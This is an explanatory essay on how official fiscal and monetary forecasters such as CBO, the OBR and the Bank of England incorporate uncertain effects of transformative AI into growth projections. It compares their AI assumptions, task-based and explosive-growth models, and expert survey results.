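# How official forecasters should treat transformative AI they cannot quantify

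## What is an official forecast for, and what makes transformative AI hard to put in one?

An official economic forecast is a projection of output, employment, prices, interest rates and the public finances that a public body publishes so that other people can make decisions from a common set of numbers. In the United States the main fiscal forecaster is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974. Its British counterpart, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), dates from 2010. Central banks forecast to set interest rates. All of them must now forecast without knowing whether artificial intelligence will leave growth about where it is or change it by more than anything in their records. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what each institution uses its forecast for.

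### Who forecasts, and for whom

CBO works for Congress. Every year it publishes a baseline, a set of ten-year projections of spending, revenue and the economy which assumes that current law generally stays in place. Congress uses the baseline as a benchmark, measuring a bill by how far it would move the budget away from the baseline. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, the projections "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes". In the February 2026 baseline, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101 per cent of GDP to 120 per cent in 2036.

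The agency also estimates the cost of roughly a thousand bills a year. CBO explains that each estimate is a single amount, which lawmakers can use to enforce budget rules, and that the baseline has the same legal role because it helps determine which bills face enforcement procedures. A range would better reflect the uncertainty, but a committee chair could not easily use one to rule a bill out of order.

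The OBR uses its forecast to judge whether the government is on course to meet its own fiscal targets. Before 2010 the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, signed off the Treasury's own forecasts, which the Institute for Government describes as consistently over-optimistic. The OBR now produces forecasts at least twice a year, looking at least five years ahead. The government's main target, which HM Treasury (2026) set out in its fiscal charter, is a surplus on the current budget in 2029-30, meaning that revenue must cover day-to-day spending. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the government meets that target by £15 billion. Receipts and spending will each exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of the forecast, so a slight change in the OBR's view of growth can wipe out the margin and push the chancellor towards higher taxes. Thwaites and Christensen (2025),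 in *Trend setters*, expected this to happen before the November 2025 Budget.

A central bank both makes the forecast and acts on it. The Bank of England raised its main interest rate to 4 per cent in early November 2026, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published with the decision, gave a central projection and two scenarios. Reuters (2026) reported that in April, when the war in Iran was causing energy prices to swing, the Bank had replaced its single forecast with three scenarios. Such decisions depend on two quantities that nobody can observe and that AI could change: potential output, which is the output the economy can sustain without rising inflation, and the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that keeps output at that level with inflation stable.

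AI policy bodies do a different job from official forecasters. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the European Union's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. Ministers, regulators and developers use this work to decide which safeguards to require and how soon. These decisions depend on how fast AI will develop, but they are not tied to an official forecast of economic growth.

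### How a growth forecast is put together

Over a decade, booms and slumps mostly wash out, and what remains is the growth of potential output. To project it, CBO (2019) uses a standard framework, the Solow growth model, which has three inputs: hours of labour, the services of capital (machines, buildings, software), and total factor productivity, or TFP. In growth rates the model comes to

growth of output ≈ growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

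where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in textbook examples. Subtracting the growth of labour from both sides gives a more useful form:

growth of output per hour ≈ growth of TFP + α × (growth of capital − growth of labour)

Economists call the last term capital deepening: more equipment for each hour of work.

In its October figures, the OBR expects labour supply to grow by about a third of a per cent a year in the medium term and output per hour to grow by 1.1 per cent in 2031, which together make potential growth of nearly 1½ per cent. TFP accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of the growth in output per hour, and capital deepening for roughly the remaining 0.3.

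Forecasters can count future workers with some confidence, because most of them are already alive. TFP is another matter. CBO defines its growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital do not explain, so every error in measuring those two ends up in it. In September 2026 Britain's statistical office changed its method for counting hours worked, and its estimate of growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 went from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent a year. That revision to the past is three times the size of the boost that the OBR expects from AI. (It made little difference to output per worker, which the OBR says matters more for tax revenue.)

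No theory predicts TFP well, so forecasters rely on its past growth. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explained that CBO starts from a weighted average of the past 25 years of TFP growth and then adds the effects of anything that departs significantly from that record. These adjustments tend to be small. In one of Betz's examples, an extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cutting other spending, raises GDP in 2034 by 0.12 per cent.

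### Why a tenth of a point matters

Because growth compounds, something that adds x to the growth rate every year makes output after ten years higher by about (1 + x)¹⁰ − 1. The right-hand column below applies the extra growth to an economy that would otherwise grow by 1.8 per cent a year, the average for 2027 to 2036 in CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026).

| Extra growth each year | Gain in output after ten years | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
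|---|---|---|
| none | none | 119.5 |
| 0.1 pp | 1.0% | 120.7 |
| 1 pp | 10.5% | 131.8 |
| 5 pp | 62.9% | 193.1 |

(A percentage point, pp, is the unit for differences between growth rates. The simple formula slightly overstates the gain when the economy is already growing: at 5 pp the last column implies 61.5 per cent.)

Official forecasts today are at the low end of that range. CBO's forecast includes 0.1 percentage points of growth a year from AI, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Fortune (2026) reported the matching effect on output, an increase of 1 per cent by 2036.

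The effect of the extra 0.1 percentage points (pp) also depends on whether it is added to TFP growth or output growth. Faster TFP growth raises the return on investment, so capital grows faster too. In the Solow model, a permanent rise in TFP growth eventually raises output growth by 1/(1 − α) times as much, where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, adding 0.1 pp to TFP growth eventually adds 0.15 pp to output growth.

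Even the smallest of these numbers matters to a budget. The 2024 edition of CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* estimated that productivity growth 0.1 pp slower each year would add $304 billion to deficits over ten years, against a projected total of $20 trillion. In Britain, the OBR has estimated that productivity growth 0.5 pp above its forecast would lower annual borrowing by about £50 billion by 2030-31, while growth 0.5 pp below it would raise borrowing by about £40 billion. Both figures are more than twice the £15 billion margin on the fiscal target.

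### The middle of what?

A central forecast is the single path that a forecaster presents as its main judgement. It can be the mode (the most likely outcome), the median (the outcome with equal chances above and below it) or the mean (the average of all outcomes weighted by their probabilities). The three are the same when outcomes are spread symmetrically around the most likely one.

With AI, the mode, median and mean can differ, so forecasters who agree on every probability could still publish different numbers. Suppose, using invented odds, that AI has a 45 per cent chance of adding nothing to annual growth, a 35 per cent chance of adding 0.5 pp and a 20 per cent chance of adding 5 pp. The mode is zero, the median is 0.5 pp and the mean is about 1.2 pp (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 5).

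The OBR has effectively chosen the median. Because it must judge whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting its targets, it aims for forecasts with, in its words, a 50 per cent chance of the outturn on either side. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which is less precise but suggests a similar choice. A median doesn't depend on how extreme the outcomes at either end are. If the 5 pp in the example were 15 pp, the mean would rise to about 3.2 pp, but the median would stay at 0.5 pp. A fiscal forecaster can therefore do its job properly and still publish a number that doesn't reflect the most dramatic possibilities.

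### Four ways of not knowing

The invented odds above also hide the problem of where real odds would come from. Economists distinguish between several situations that people ordinarily lump together as uncertainty.

Under risk, the easiest case, the odds are known, as with the roll of a die. Under parameter uncertainty, people trust their picture of how something works but do not know the size of an effect. A cook with a new oven knows that turning up the dial browns the bread sooner, but not by how many minutes. Under model uncertainty, people are also unsure how the thing works. When a car will not start, the cause may be the battery, the fuel pump or something the driver has never heard of, and each calls for a different repair. Under ambiguity, also called Knightian or deep uncertainty, no single set of odds deserves trust. Parents face this when they wonder which trades will pay well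 when their newborn is forty.

Official forecasts mostly express uncertainty as risk. The OBR surrounds its central forecast with a fan chart, whose shaded bands show the probability of different outcomes. It bases the width of the bands on its past forecast errors. Using this method, it estimates a one-in-five chance that GDP growth will exceed 2¼ per cent in 2027. The OBR notes that the method assumes future errors will resemble past ones, and warns that they will probably differ.

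### What sets transformative AI apart

Transformative AI here means AI that raises growth, displaces labour or shifts income far beyond anything in the data used to estimate official models. Most new technologies have much smaller effects, and forecasters rarely need to name them. TFP growth over the last 25 years already includes the effects of smartphones and cloud computing, so a forecaster who extends the average implicitly assumes that inventions of about that importance will keep arriving. An AI of similar importance would need no separate entry in the forecast.

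Transformative AI would break this arrangement because the average would contain nothing like it. If the economy grew 5 percentage points faster than the OBR expects for 2027, it would grow by about 6 per cent, and past forecast errors offer little help in judging how likely that is.

Transformative AI would also move several variables at once, whereas the official rules of thumb change one at a time. In CBO's 2024 figures, productivity growth 0.1 pp faster would cut ten-year deficits by about $304 billion, but interest rates 0.1 pp higher would add $324 billion. If AI did both, and the two effects simply added up, deficits would be slightly larger despite the faster growth. This is plausible, since CBO already gives faster productivity growth as one reason it expects interest rates to stay above their average of the past decade. AI could also reduce the labour share, the part of national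 income that goes to workers. The OBR points out that labour income bears the highest effective tax rate of any British tax base, so if income moved from wages to profits, revenue could be lower than expected even if GDP grew rapidly. Scaling up the rule of thumb also soon gives absurd answers. Productivity growth 5 pp faster, fifty times the 0.1 pp in the rule, would cut deficits by $15 trillion, three quarters of all the borrowing that CBO projected for the decade. That figure isn't credible, because tax receipts, benefits and interest rates would also change if growth more than tripled.

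Timing makes this worse. When a technology takes forty years to spread, only a small part of its effect falls within a five- or ten-year forecast, and the forecaster can adjust a little at each round. AI might spread faster. The share of British businesses that reported using it doubled from 15 to 30 per cent in two years, according to the survey that the OBR cites. Use is a long way from transformation, but if transformation did come within the forecast period, it would affect budgets that governments are setting now.

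### Stating a forecast and choosing a policy

What a forecaster should say is a separate question from what a policymaker should do, and fiscal institutions are designed to keep the two apart. CBO makes no policy recommendations, and the OBR says its charter bars it from commenting on the merits of policies. Central banks both forecast and set policy, but they still distinguish between the two. The Bank of England publishes simulations of how interest rates might respond in each of its scenarios, and says that these inform its committee's decisions but do not dictate them.

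The British fiscal target shows why forecasts should be kept separate from policy decisions. On the OBR's October forecast, the government has a 56 per cent chance of meeting the target. A chancellor who wanted a 60 per cent chance would need a planned surplus of about £25 billion in 2029-30 instead of £15 billion, and a 70 per cent chance would require about £50 billion. The right choice depends on how bad it would be to miss the target, compared with the harm from higher taxes or lower spending now. Two chancellors could reasonably disagree about that even if they both accepted the whole forecast.

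Forecasters currently include a small effect for AI, and there are three main alternatives. They could assume no effect in the baseline until the evidence is firmer. They could publish scenarios, which are coherent accounts of what would follow from stated assumptions, with or without probabilities attached. Or governments and central banks could rely less on the forecast and use robust methods to choose policies that still work reasonably well when the model is wrong. One such method, robust control, picks the policy that does best when the model is wrong in the most damaging way within a stated limit. Another, minimax regret, picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

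Leaving AI out of the baseline and using robust control conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a decision about what to publish and the second is a way of choosing what to do. A fiscal authority could assume no AI effect in its baseline and publish alarming scenarios alongside it, and a finance minister who reads both could still choose the tax plan that works acceptably in the widest range of those scenarios.

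## What AI effect do official forecasts contain today?

The best-known fiscal forecasters now assume that AI will add something to growth. CBO's February 2026 baseline includes 0.1 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth from AI, and the OBR's October 2026 forecast includes a boost that reaches 0.2 points a year. The White House assumes the whole economy will grow by 3 per cent a year and appears to count on AI for part of that. The three figures are hard to compare because they cover different parts of the economy and different periods, and the White House figure doesn't separate AI from other sources of growth.

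### CBO's tenth of a point

CBO took about a year to go from describing AI's effects to putting a number on them. In December 2024, CBO (2024) described how AI could affect the economy and the federal budget, and called the direction, size and timing of the budgetary effects uncertain. In July 2025, Betz's examples of the adjustments CBO makes to its productivity trend included immigration, tax breaks for research and even auctions of radio spectrum, but not AI. In a January 2026 update on the economy to 2028, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. CBO published its ten-year figure in February.

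Press reports described that figure loosely. Lawder and Cowan, for instance, called it a boost to GDP of about 10 basis points (0.1 pp) a year. Dynan, Elmendorf (who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015) and Sheiner give a more exact account in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). They report that CBO adds 0.1 pp a year to total factor productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about three quarters of the economy and excludes farming, government and some other activities.

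Under that definition, 0.1 pp of extra TFP growth directly adds only 0.075 pp a year to GDP growth (0.1 × 0.75), or about 0.75 per cent to GDP after ten years. The rest of the 1 per cent of extra output that CBO expects by 2036 comes from investment, since firms add equipment when productivity rises. Dynan and colleagues estimate that TFP growth 0.5 pp faster in the same sector would raise GDP by about 5 per cent after a decade. CBO's 0.1 pp is a fifth as large, which implies a gain of about 1 per cent, consistent with its forecast.

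CBO's reasoning was cautious. According to Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, the agency expected the "generative AI applications currently in production" to make businesses more efficient, but only gradually, because firms take years to work such technologies into their processes. CBO's estimate used economic developments up to 3 December 2025, so those applications don't include any model released in 2026.

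AI doesn't visibly accelerate growth in CBO's baseline. CBO projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 per cent a year from 2031 to 2036. Growth slows because output per potential worker grows more slowly in the later years. CBO expects businesses to be using generative AI more widely by then, but other forces outweigh whatever AI adds to growth.

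One of those forces is a smaller workforce. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reported that CBO had cut its projection of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million, largely because of lower immigration, and had called AI an "offsetting factor". If all 2.4 million would have worked, in a labour force of about 170 million, the lost output in the Solow model would be a little over 0.9 per cent (2.4/170 × ⅔), enough to cancel nearly all of the gain from AI.

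CBO also named AI as one of the main uncertainties in its forecast, as Bove noted, but its published ranges cover the economy as a whole. CBO estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 per cent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 2.4 percentage points wide, 24 times the AI adjustment, and it doesn't separate uncertainty about AI from uncertainty about inflation, immigration or the next recession.

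### After 2036

CBO also projects the budget thirty years ahead, but Dynan and colleagues note that it has not published its AI assumption for the later decades. The omission matters even though the boost is small, because the effect on output depends on how long the boost lasts. If their estimates are scaled down again, a boost of 0.1 pp that lasted for thirty years would leave output about 3 per cent higher in 2056, compared with about 1 per cent if the boost stopped in 2036.

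There is a serious case that AI's boost to productivity growth will be mostly temporary. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), an academic projection, not an official one, starts from the tasks that people do at work. It estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 per cent of current GDP, with the greatest exposure in occupations around the 80th percentile of earnings. As firms adopt the technology, its contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 pp in 2032. Once adoption is complete, growth returns to trend, apart from a lasting 0.04 pp from shifts between sectors. Output is 1.5 per cent higher by 2035, one and a half times the gain that CBO projects for 2036.

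A ten-year average can't show whether a rise is temporary or permanent. Both could average 0.1 percentage points a year in a baseline that stops in 2036, but they would have very different consequences for a pension system.

In July, Dynan and colleagues based their analysis on the February figure, which was still current. In August, CBO raised its estimate of the 2026 deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, mostly because of lower tariff revenue, according to Inland News Today's *Deficit will be $200B more than initially anticipated* (2026). Columbia Gorge News reported that Elmendorf would use a larger AI effect than CBO's, though he doubts anybody can know the right number.

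### The OBR's two tenths

Britain's OBR added AI to its forecast in November 2025, at the same time as a downgrade. It cut its forecast for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year, according to Resultsense (2025), a commentary for business readers. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* puts growth at 0.7 per cent in 2026, rising slowly to 1.0 per cent in 2030. The OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published the same day as the forecast, explains its reasoning and has an annex on AI.

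The AI effect therefore made the downgrade smaller. The new 1.0 per cent forecast includes 0.2 pp from AI, which leaves 0.8 per cent for everything else. If the old 1.3 per cent forecast made no allowance for AI, the OBR cut its forecast of non-AI productivity growth by 0.5 pp, and the AI effect offset two fifths of that cut.

In its October 2026 outlook, the OBR still expects AI to boost productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year "by the medium ...", and calls the scale and timing of any effect highly uncertain. It left its forecast for underlying TFP growth unchanged. The small improvement in its productivity forecast since March comes mainly from higher business investment.

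Over the first five years, the OBR's AI effect raises output only slightly more than CBO's, because the OBR's builds up to 0.2 pp while CBO's is a steady 0.1 pp. If the OBR's effect rises in equal steps, from 0.04 pp in the first year to 0.20 pp in the fifth, output is about 0.6 per cent higher at the end (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.16 + 0.20). CBO's effect raises output by about 0.5 per cent over the same period. By the fifth year, however, the OBR's effect is adding to output roughly twice as fast as CBO's, so the gap is widening.

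The Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) forecast ends just as AI's effect might become large. Bloomberg Law's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR thought AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect coming in the second half of the decade. That figure is an upper estimate, not a central one. An assessment against a fiscal target for 2029-30 will therefore include almost none of the effect, however likely it is.

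In October the OBR looked for signs of AI in the data. It reasoned that productivity should speed up first in the industries that produce AI and later in those that adopt it. Using administrative records, it compared the annual growth of output per worker in three periods:

| Sector | 2016 to 2019 | 2022 to autumn 2024 | End of 2024 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and communications | 5.6% | 1.3% | 7.6% |
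| Professional and technical services | 1.1% | −0.8% | 3.7% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.1% | −3.3% | 3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | −2.0% | 2.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | −3.9% | 0.3% |

The first two rows are consistent with AI already having an effect. But growth also sped up in hotels and restaurants, which probably use little AI, while finance grew more slowly than before the pandemic. The technology sector was already growing quickly before generative AI existed. The OBR described such figures as volatile over short periods and did not change its forecast in response.

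American evidence is similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found rapid adoption and a steep rise in spending on data centres, but only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. It attributed the recent pickup in American productivity to factors that probably predate the spread of generative AI. The two budget offices' numbers are therefore judgements about the future, with little support yet from measured effects on the whole economy.

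The OBR doesn't treat every uncertain effect in this way. In its October outlook, it says the Employment Rights Act 2025, which strengthens protections for British workers, will probably reduce potential output, but it makes no explicit adjustment because the size of the effect is too uncertain. AI's effect also has a likely direction and an unknown size, yet the OBR includes a number for it. A forecaster aiming for the median would ordinarily include a best guess for both, and leaving the Act out amounts to guessing zero. Uncertainty alone can't explain the difference, but the OBR may have had better evidence on AI or expected the Act's effect to be too small to matter.

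### Three per cent in Washington, and the IMF

AEI pointed out that the Trump administration assumes growth of 3.0 per cent a year, while CBO assumes 1.8 per cent. After ten years, the economy would be about 12 per cent larger at the administration's rate than at CBO's (1.03¹⁰ ÷ 1.018¹⁰ ≈ 1.124). CBO's forecast includes an AI effect that makes the economy 1 per cent larger.

It is unclear how much of the 3 per cent depends on AI. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) says AI appears to be a significant part of the calculation. Together with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the faster growth lets the administration project that the deficit will halve over ten years, whereas CBO projects a rise from $1.9 trillion to $3.1 trillion. For AI to close the whole gap between the two growth forecasts, it would need to add about 1.3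 percentage points a year, thirteen times the AI effect in CBO's forecast.

AI doesn't have to explain the whole gap between the two forecasts, because they also differ in purpose. CBO assumes that current law stays in place, while a president's budget assumes that Congress will enact the president's policies. Some of the gap therefore reflects the administration's belief in its own tax cuts and deregulation. But the administration does cite AI elsewhere, and Lawder and Cowan described AI-driven productivity as a linchpin of its case for lower interest rates.

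The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose projections many national forecasters use for the world economy, also includes AI in its forecasts, but mostly through current spending. According to the OBR's summary of the IMF's July 2026 update, world growth will slow from 3.4 per cent in 2025 to 3.0 per cent in 2026, and the growth and adoption of AI are helping the technology sector offset part of the damage from higher energy prices. Building a data centre raises GDP in the year of construction, even if the AI that runs in it never makes another firm more productive. An AI boom can therefore raise a short-term forecast without changing the forecaster's view of potential output.

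| Body | Date | AI assumption | Horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | +0.1 pp a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business; output 1% higher by 2036 | Ten years; later years unpublished | Adjustment on top of a 25-year average of TFP growth |
| OBR | October 2026, keeping its TFP judgement of November 2025 | +0.2 pp a year to productivity growth by the medium term | Five years | Committee's judgement, informed by its own analysis of AI |
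| US administration | 2026 | Not separate; total growth of 3.0% a year | Ten years | Assumes the president's policies; AI appears to be a significant part |
| IMF | July 2026 | No separate figure in the OBR's summary; world growth of 3.0% | 2026 | AI investment and adoption partly offset the energy shock |

### On top of the trend, or part of it?

CBO adds its AI effect to a 25-year average of TFP growth, which treats AI as an addition to past growth. But that average already includes the gains from earlier inventions, and productivity will keep growing at the old rate only if new gains replace them. According to Quartz, CBO acknowledged in February that AI might speed up the development of new products and tasks, or might only keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades.

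Dynan and colleagues take seriously the second possibility, that AI could raise productivity while other sources of growth weaken, leaving total growth unchanged. They cite Jones (2026), who shows that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even though major technologies arrived only occasionally. Electricity and computers were enormously important but did not permanently raise the long-run growth rate, though growth might have slowed without them.

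Simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. The AI adjustment in a baseline like CBO's measures the departure from the past average, so

AI's whole contribution = published adjustment + decline in the contribution of everything else

Suppose that TFP has grown by 1.0 per cent a year over the last 25 years, and that older technologies and other sources will contribute 0.3 points less to annual growth over the next decade. Without AI, growth would then be 0.7 per cent. A forecaster who publishes 1.1 per cent and labels the extra 0.1 points as AI is implicitly relying on AI for 0.4 points. A forecaster who extends the old trend of 1.0 per cent, with no entry for AI, is still relying on it for 0.3 points.

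Betz said in 2025 that CBO was working to better align the effects of recent policies and other factors with its underlying TFP trend. As AI-driven growth enters the historical record, the 25-year average will begin to include some of it, and adding an unchanged adjustment would count that part twice. The present total is also easy to misread. Columbia Gorge News described the AI boost as additional to the 1.1 per cent annual productivity growth that CBO projects over thirty years, whereas Dynan and colleagues treat it as already included.

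The OBR expects British output per hour to grow by 1.1 per cent in 2031, with AI contributing about 0.2 percentage points and everything else about 0.9. When official data showed past growth of 0.4 per cent a year, this forecast implied a strong recovery even without AI. In September the data were revised to show past growth of 1.0 per cent a year, so the same forecast now implies that growth without AI would fall slightly short of its past rate, and that AI makes up the difference. The OBR will decide in its next forecast whether the new data should alter its view.

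The distinction matters most if the expected gains from AI don't arrive. If AI only adds 0.1 percentage points to growth, losing it would lower growth by 0.1 points and, under CBO's 2024 rule of thumb, add about $300 billion to ten-year deficits. In the example where AI also replaces 0.3 points of fading growth, the published baseline would look the same, but losing AI's contribution would lower growth by 0.4 points and add about $1.2 trillion to deficits.

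## Why can nobody give the effect of AI a reliable probability distribution?

CBO's 0.1 percentage points and the OBR's 0.2 are single figures, with no odds given for much larger effects. To estimate those odds, a forecaster could add up AI's savings task by task, model an economy in which AI does research, survey experts, or look at bond prices. All four methods are least reliable for the outcomes that would matter most.

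### Adding up the tasks

The simplest method treats the economy as a long list of tasks and estimates how much AI saves on each. In its best-known version, which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024, the gain comes to

gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms automate × labour cost saved on each × labour's share of the cost

A task is exposed if AI could do it or greatly speed it up. With inputs close to Acemoglu's, 20 per cent of tasks are exposed, AI is worth using for 23 per cent of those within ten years, it cuts their labour costs by 27 per cent, and labour makes up 57 per cent of their total costs. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year, a little below what CBO now assumes.

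Nobody knows any of these inputs precisely, and errors in them multiply. In the illustration below, each input in the right-hand column is at most double the one beside it, but the result is ten times as large.

| Input | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those that firms automate | 25% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 25% | 45% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 50% | 70% |
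| TFP gain over ten years | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.06 pp | 0.6 pp |

Economists' actual estimates have differed by this much. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also published an estimate in 2024, of about 0.7 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a page updated in November 2026, notes that their estimate used the same formula as Acemoglu's and differed only in its inputs.

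Even the first input, exposure to AI, depends on how it is defined. The Penn Wharton Budget Model counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It draws on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, in which human raters and ChatGPT assessed whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Those ratings describe what GPT-4, released in 2023, could do.

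*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updated the cost saving with an experiment on consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the best models was associated with an 8 per cent fall in the time a task took. If that continued for ten years, tasks would take 57 per cent less time (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wage, the paper also assumes that automation stays profitable, which removes most of the discount Acemoglu applied for slow adoption. It estimates that productivity would rise by about 20 per cent over the decade, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

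The formula limits the possible gain from AI, however generous the inputs. If AI could do every task, every firm used it and labour costs fell to zero, a labour share of 0.57 would give a gain of 57 per cent, or about 4.6 per cent a year for a decade. The method holds the list of tasks fixed and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention, so a forecaster who relies on it rules out explosive growth before looking at any evidence.

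### Letting AI do the research

Growth models can include AI's effect, but their results depend heavily on bottlenecks. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls these weak links, meaning tasks that hold back everything else however cheap the rest becomes. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his favourite precedent, which is that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth per person has stayed near 2 per cent a year.

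Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper, work out what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Automating all of it then gives:

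| Elasticity σ | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Their reasons are good, but they come from an economy in which machines had never done most cognitive work.

These are one-off gains. For growth to keep accelerating, ideas have to pay for more ideas. Call the stock of useful ideas Q and spending on research R. A common way of writing the growth of ideas, which Jones and Tonetti adopt, is

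growth rate of Q = constant × R^λ × Q^(φ − 1)

Here λ measures how far extra research speeds up discovery, and φ measures how far old ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Suppose that 1 per cent more ideas eventually raises output by k per cent, and that research spending rises in step with output. Then R varies with Q^k, and the growth rate of ideas varies with Q^(λk + φ − 1). Leaving population growth aside, growth accelerates without limit if that exponent is positive, which means that

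λk ÷ (1 − φ) > 1

Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier work on how much harder ideas have become to find. With those values, k must exceed 3. Automation raises k because each task that passes from people to machines starts to improve at the machines' faster rate.

When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American private business, the ratio on the left of the condition is 0.95, just short of the threshold. Growth per person creeps up to 2.5 per cent by 2075. When they instead let the whole economy behave like the computer industry, the ratio is 2.06, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Nobody should take infinite income literally. It marks the point where the model stops describing anything.)

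The data behind this choice are thin. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call heroic. Small errors in the ratio can also change the result greatly. When the ratio is below 1 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, the model's long-run growth rate, in per cent, is the ratio divided by one minus the ratio. A ratio of 0.95 gives growth of 19 per cent a year in the very long run, while 0.90 gives 9 per cent.

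Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that the parameters would stay fixed. AI might help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ, and firms would have strong reason to aim their research at the bottlenecks. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, the threshold for k would fall from 3 to 2. The cautious version of the model, with a k of about 2.85, would then explode as well.

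Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar condition by a different method, modelling several research sectors that improve one another. Growth explodes if the feedback between sectors, together with the feedback from output to research budgets, outweighs diminishing returns. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the vast majority of weak links would have to be removed first, which delays the large gains. Both positions are coherent, and the disagreement turns on how quickly the last difficult tasks can be automated.

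Waiting for more data may not settle the probabilities. Jones and Tonetti run the private-business version of their model under three assumptions. In one, people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year. In another, machines take over every task and growth explodes. The third lies in between. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

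*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models growth under different assumed paths for AI's capabilities. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 if change is modest, but growth reaches 15 per cent a year if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. The model calculates the consequences of each path but doesn't estimate how likely that path is.

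### Asking the experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to collect such views in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts they invited completed it.

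Respondents gave one forecast of American growth that took everything into account, and one each assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The figures below are median forecasts of average annual GDP growth, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

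| Group | All things considered, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, and only the White House's was higher. But the economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 per cent, and even in that scenario their median growth forecast for the late 2040s is below the average for 1951 to 1973. When asked why, they mostly cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity.

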